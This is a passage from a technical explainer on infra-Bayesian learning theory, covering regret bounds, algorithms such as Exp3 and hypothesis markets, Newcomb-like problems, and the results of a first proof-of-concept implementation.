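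One commenter on Demski's post suggested a similar stopping point for the digit version, the day on which the agent would have worked out the digit if Omega had never appeared. Demski wasn't sure that this day should matter. The agent eventually discovers whether the digit is odd or even both in the world where it is odd and in the imagined world where it is even, so the discovery alone gives an agent that still cares about both worlds no reason to stop.

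If the digit is even, the early market also computes it eventually, and the agent then loses almost nothing by having a policy of paying if the digit is odd. Omega will keep rewarding that policy if it reads the policy the agent has selected, but it will predict a refusal and stop if it instead works out which policy the agent would have selected after computing an odd digit.

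## Regret bounds and a first implementation for infra-Bayesian agents

Gelb's theorem shows that an infra-Bayesian agent with low regret under the correct hypothesis for a stable problem comes to follow the best policy. It doesn't show how the agent can achieve low regret when it starts with many hypotheses and doesn't know which are true.

### What low regret promises

Regret normally compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment. A hypothesis that is a set of distributions doesn't single out one environment, so Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, compare the agent with what the best action secures in the worst case. Let M(a) be the set of distributions that hypothesis M allows after action a. The value of a is the lowest expected reward under any distribution in M(a), and V(M) is the value of the best action. The regret over T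 rounds is then

max over environments consistent with M of [T · V(M) − expected total reward].

An environment is consistent with M if the distribution that follows each action a is always in M(a). The distribution can change every round, even in response to what the agent did earlier. Several hypotheses can be true of one environment. An agent with low regret under all of them earns, on average, close to the highest V(M) among them, or more.

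This guarantee can be weak. In an example from *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, one lever pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and a second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The second lever pays at least 0.4 per round on average, so V(M) is 0.4. Suppose the actual probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that always pulls the second lever has zero regret under this hypothesis, yet over 1,000 rounds it earns on average 300 less than it could have.

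A narrower hypothesis gives a stronger guarantee. If the agent also considers the hypothesis that the first lever gives a reward with probability at least 0.65, low regret under that hypothesis requires earning about 0.65 a round. But a hypothesis that allows anything has a V(M) of 0, so every policy has zero regret under it.

A regret bound that compared the agent with the best action in hindsight would be a stronger guarantee, but Appel and Kosoy cite a result by Tian and colleagues that rules this out in general. In some problems with multi-step episodes, regret measured this way must grow exponentially with the number of steps per episode.

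The definition of a learnable class is the same as before, except that it uses this regret instead of the usual one. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that hypotheses form a learnable class if the allowed distributions depend only on the current action. The proof uses the same policy as for ordinary bandits, which plays the action with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often.

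Under this policy, the agent still averages about 0.4 even if an adversary makes the first lever pay well for a while and then badly. The second lever's average settles at 0.4 or more, and the agent abandons the first lever once that lever's average drops below the second's. The bad rounds can therefore only cancel out what the first lever had overpaid earlier.

Kosoy proved a similar result for problems with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can always reach any state from any other, whatever the environment does. This condition excludes traps. Using sets of distributions doesn't help with traps, because a set can have just one member, so the heaven and hell pair is still unlearnable.

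### Treating each hypothesis as a lever

The simplest learner works when time divides into episodes, nothing carries over between them, and there are only K hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the designer computes the policy with the best worst case in one episode. The agent then chooses among these policies with Exp3, a standard algorithm for bandit problems in which an adversary can change the payoffs. With losses between 0 and 1, it works as follows.

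1. Give every hypothesis a weight of 1.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a hypothesis with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its policy until the episode ends.
3. If the hypothesis had probability p and the episode's loss was ℓ, multiply its weight by exp(−ηℓ/p). Leave the other weights alone.

Dividing by p compensates for the fact that the agent rarely tests hypotheses with low weights. If the learning rate η is √(2 ln K/(NK)), the expected total loss over N episodes exceeds that of any one of the policies by at most

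√(2NK ln K).

In every episode, the policy for a true hypothesis achieves at least the value that the hypothesis guarantees, so the same bound applies to the agent's regret. With four hypotheses and 10,000 episodes, the bound is about 333, or 0.033 per episode.

Exp3 uses only the losses, so it also works with Newcomb-like hypotheses, including those in which probability mass disappears when the agent contradicts a prediction. As with any bandit algorithm that tries out whole policies, the agent learns to one-box only if Omega responds to the policy drawn for the episode and not just to the probabilities used to draw it. In a comment on *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Kosoy warns that assuming a source of randomness the environment can never observe undermines the infra-Bayesian treatment of Newcomb-like problems.

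Another limitation is that the bound guarantees only what a policy secures in a single episode. In the full-box version of Newcomb's problem with 1 percent noise, one-boxing and two-boxing on a full box both have a worst-case loss of 0.99 in a single episode. The designer could therefore attach either policy to the correct hypothesis. Using every policy as a lever would avoid this, but it would require more levers.

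Kosoy considers Exp3 an easy answer that misses the point, because it reduces the problem to blind trial and error, and she wants an agent that can exploit regularities in the world. Exp3 uses none of the agent's observations except its loss, and an episode spent on one hypothesis gives it no information about the others. If the hypotheses differ in 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million of them, and the bound guarantees an average regret below 0.1 only after about 2.9 billion episodes.

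### Learning from observations

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) shows what an agent can gain by using its other observations. In one example, an algorithm sets the traffic lights in a small city every day. Drivers from a residential area go to the beach or the cinema, and their routes cross a third road. A hypothesis fixes the expected traffic on the third road and the expected total of beach and cinema trips, but leaves the split between the two destinations open because it may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves.

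There are infinitely many light settings, so the agent can't test them one by one. Drivers may also change their behavior abruptly at some setting, which rules out the usual methods for adversarial bandits with infinitely many actions. But the agent sees how many trips people make each day, and it can learn something about the two unknown numbers from this, whatever setting it used.

Kosoy's algorithm builds on the upper-confidence-bound method, in which an agent acts on the most favorable estimate consistent with its data. The agent then either does well or gets data that correct the estimate. Kosoy's regret bound for this example grows as √N over N rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. She also shows that regret can grow only logarithmically when the best option has a clear lead.

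Her general bound requires hypotheses with a linear structure. Each hypothesis is a point in a space of Z dimensions, and linear equations determine which distributions it allows after each action. The regret over N rounds is of order Z²√(WN) times factors that depend on the geometry of the sets, where W is the number of equations. Appel and Kosoy later reduced Z² to Z. With ten dimensions, the agent then needs about a hundredth as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret.

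Bandits have no state that the agent's actions can change. *Crisp supra decision processes*, another post in Gelb's sequence, adds states, using tiger conservation as an example. Each year, a group either manages a tiger population or does nothing. The yearly probability of extinction is 0.06 under management and between 0.08 and 0.2 otherwise, depending on conditions that the group can't estimate. Over ten years, constant management gives the tigers a 54 percent chance of survival. Doing nothing gives them between 11 and 43 percent, so the group can choose management without knowing how the conditions change.

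Such a problem is equivalent to a game against an opponent who picks the next state's distribution from the allowed set. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian and colleagues studied agents that have to learn a game like this without seeing the opponent's moves. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, their algorithm has a regret of order

H² · (SAT²)^(1/3),

measured against what the agent could secure if it knew the game. The algorithm is also computationally efficient.

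Appel and Kosoy improved the bound to H√(S³AT), assuming rewards small enough that an episode's expected total can stay within 1. Without that assumption, Tian and colleagues' bound has an extra factor of H. The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with S. After allowing for the extra factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A. With ten states and two actions, that is more than 20 million episodes.

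Appel and Kosoy's algorithm also isn't computationally efficient. They know of an efficient algorithm whose regret grows as √T, but it requires the agent to see the opponent's moves. That requirement makes little sense when the "opponent" stands for whatever the agent doesn't understand about its environment. Whether an efficient algorithm can achieve √T growth without this information is an open problem.

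Sets of distributions can also replace an exact model that is too large to learn. *Crisp supra decision processes* describes merging several states into one and allowing every distribution that any of the merged states could produce. The resulting hypothesis is true of the full problem, so a bound on the agent's loss under that hypothesis also holds in the full problem. The agent gives up some precision but has fewer states to learn about.

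### A market among hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy derive their bounds from a general method that extends work by Foster and colleagues on exact hypotheses. In each round, the agent estimates the distribution of observations after every action. It then chooses a random mix of actions, both to get nearly as much reward as the remaining hypotheses predict and to gather evidence against those that predict more than it gets. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how far the agent's reward may have to fall short of the predicted reward when its actions reveal little.

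The estimates come from a prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true but the market's estimate lies far outside its set of distributions, its bettor makes a profit on average. No bettor can win more than all the wealth in the market, so this can't go on forever. With probability at least 1 − δ, the market's total error relative to a true hypothesis is at most

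ln(2K/δ),

where K is again the number of hypotheses. For δ = 0.01, this is about 12 with a thousand hypotheses and 19 with a million. Under Exp3, the same increase in K would make the regret bound about 45 times higher. (The total regret in Appel and Kosoy's method also depends on the decision-estimation coefficient, which can be large if the hypotheses are hard to tell apart.)

The market also needs a pessimist that bets that rewards will be lower than estimated. Suppose that, under a true hypothesis, a lever's average reward is at least 0.7. The actual average is 0.8, but the market keeps estimating 0.9. This estimate is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor has no reason to bet against it, and the agent will overvalue the lever. The pessimist profits by betting against the estimate until the market corrects it.

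The post announcing *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* notes that this closely resembles Garrabrant's logical inductors. Both use traders' limited wealth to correct errors, but here the traders bet on observations instead of mathematical statements.

The method also helps to determine which classes are learnable. Suppose the market's total errors grow at most as T to a power below 1. If the decision-estimation coefficient shrinks fast enough as the allowed error shrinks, regret also grows at most as T to a power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than any power of the allowed error, no algorithm can achieve such a regret bound. Between these extremes, the upper and lower bounds on regret are far apart, growing in one case as T^(3/4) and T^(1/2) respectively.

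### Do the bounds cover predictors?

| Learner | Hypotheses | Order of regret over T rounds or episodes | Can mass disappear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | K episodic hypotheses | √(KT) | Yes, if Omega responds to the policy drawn |
| Tian and colleagues | Games with states | H²(SAT²)^(1/3) | No |
| Kosoy | Linear bandits | Z²√(WT) | No |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear bandits | Z√(WT) | No |
| Appel and Kosoy | Games with states | H√(S³AT) | No |

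(The table leaves out logarithms and the geometric factors for linear bandits.)

In the last four rows, the probabilities in every distribution add up to 1, so a hypothesis can't rule out a wrong prediction by removing its probability mass. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* reflects this division by covering the known regret bounds first, then supracontributions, and then Newcomb-like problems.

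A designer can fit Newcomb's problem into Appel and Kosoy's framework by treating a whole policy as a single action, which their theorem allows. A hypothesis could then assign $1,000,000 to one-boxing and $1,000 to two-boxing. This works if Omega responds to the policy that the agent actually draws. But the hypothesis has to specify the outcomes of each policy directly, and the bound for games with states no longer applies, because it assumes that the next state depends on the agent's action and not on a prediction.

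Kosoy describes counterfactual mugging using hypotheses that combine hidden states with disappearing mass. Before either of her two papers appeared, she acknowledged that nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for these hypotheses, though she thought it very likely that one exists. Neither paper gives such a bound.

### How much the guarantees are worth

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the guarantees anyone can currently prove for infra-Bayesian learners in general environments are "pretty weak", though the theory may be a step toward better ones. It accompanies a less technical post by the same author, *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*.

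The post returns to the agent that takes the worse of two actions as long as its observations alternate between good and bad. Suppose a bad observation brings a loss of 10 and the worse action a loss of 1. If a hypothesis caps the probability of a bad observation below 1, the alternating pattern is very unlikely to last. If a hypothesis allows bad observations every round, the worst case is a loss of 10 a round, while the alternating pattern would bring an average loss of only 5 + 1 = 6. The pattern is never the worst case, so the agent can behave this way and still have low regret under every hypothesis of this kind.

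A hypothesis that describes only part of the pattern can remove such a flaw. Suppose the agent instead takes the worse action as long as bad observations come exactly in the rounds whose numbers are square-free (not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1). No ordinary model with finitely many states produces this sequence. But a simple infra-Bayesian hypothesis requires good observations in rounds divisible by 4 or 9 and allows any observation in the others.

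Under this hypothesis, the environment can produce bad observations in at most two thirds of rounds, for an average loss of about 6.7 a round. About 61 percent of numbers are square-free, so the square-free pattern causes an average loss of about 6.1, and the worse action adds 1, for a total of about 7.1. Because this is higher than 6.7, an agent with the flaw has substantial regret under the hypothesis, so a learner with low regret can't have the flaw.

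The remaining problem is good luck that no hypothesis explains. In the post's example, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and it expects everything else to go as badly as possible. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin. If these events are worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn, they can't be part of the worst case under any of its hypotheses. Low regret then places no limit on what the agent does next, so it might touch the stove.

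One could add hypotheses that limit how bad unexplained events are on average, but it is unclear over what period to take the average. Ever longer runs of good and bad luck would eventually break a limit based on any fixed period. Averaging over the agent's whole life doesn't work either, because hypotheses could then refer to its lifespan. One might be that stoves burn for the first half of the agent's life and turn things to gold afterward, which would take half its life to test.

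Kosoy replied that an agent touches the stove to explore, and that early chemists' experiments may have looked just as foolish. The author answered that this agent had already explored the stove and learned the result. Kosoy agreed that a regret bound alone doesn't rule out touching it again. But she expects a natural algorithm, such as one that acts on plausible hypotheses in turn, to touch the stove again only if some plausible hypothesis recommends it.

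She then proposed a stronger requirement, that the agent should converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis. She soon withdrew this, because two hypotheses can both be true without sharing an optimal policy. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior can never fully establish that touching the stove is useless, so it may have to keep touching it occasionally.

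They also disagreed about whether an agent could hold enough hypotheses to explain most of its good luck. The author doubted that one could learn much from theory about which class of hypotheses would be both broad enough and small enough. Kosoy finds it natural to assume that a suitable prior exists, partly because simple deep-learning algorithms do well in many domains.

### A first implementation

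*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents the first proof-of-concept program for an infra-Bayesian agent. The program handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over between rounds.

An infra-Bayesian belief usually contains infinitely many measures, each with an offset for the branches that didn't happen. The program stores only the corners of this set, because the lowest expected value occurs at a corner. For example, if the belief allows any probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the program stores only 0.3 and 0.7. The update rule never creates new corners, so the program only has to update the ones it has. It also counts the pulls and rewards for each lever. In each round, it calculates the worst-case expected reward of every policy on a finite list, then follows the policy with the highest.

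The first experiment tested whether the program reduces to a Bayesian agent when its belief contains a single measure. The two behaved identically in four two-lever bandit problems.

The second experiment used the levers with probabilities of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever, so on average it lost at most 0.3 a round relative to the better lever. The baselines were Bayesian agents, each certain of one combination of endpoints. An agent certain of 0.7 and 0.4 when the truth is 0.3 and 0.8 pulls the first lever and loses 0.5 a round on average.

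The comparison depends on those priors. As the paper acknowledges, a Bayesian agent that considered all the allowed probabilities equally likely would also pull the second lever. The infra-Bayesian agent also doesn't learn here. It stays with the second lever even if the first keeps paying more. The paper defends this as the safe response to a possible adversary. But the bandit policy that plays the lever with the best average so far has the same long-run guarantee of 0.4 and would also benefit if the first lever kept paying 0.7.

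In the third experiment, the agent did have something to learn. One lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In dangerous worlds, pulling the better lever also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which lever was better but none to whether the world was dangerous.

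| Dangerous worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 0.65 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.015 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. Thompson sampling barely helped the agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution substantially increased its regret. Each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls.

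In the Newcomb experiment, the transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 if the predictor expected one-boxing. With a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $2. One-boxing is better when accuracy is above 55 percent. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each level of accuracy.

The program receives the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it didn't learn that there was a predictor. The paper states that there is nothing to learn in this setting. Given these facts, each policy has only one possible expected reward, so taking the worst case makes no difference. Any agent that compares whole policies using the same information would make the same choice.

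One critic had already objected that the designer builds the answer into the infra-Bayesian treatment of Newcomb's problem by deciding which cases to rule out. The experiment doesn't resolve this objection. Kosoy replied that such problems matter mainly as tests for learning agents. In her view, ordinary reinforcement learners fail in many repeated Newcomb-like games, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the optimal reward if the game is pseudocausal. She added that this describes a standard for an agent to meet, not a concrete algorithm.

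A test of her claim would have to give the agent rival hypotheses, some with a predictor and some without, and let it find out which are true. None of the paper's experiments does this. They also don't include problems like counterfactual mugging, where the agent observes something before it acts. The paper also reports that its agents' regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The planned next step is to extend the program to problems with several steps.
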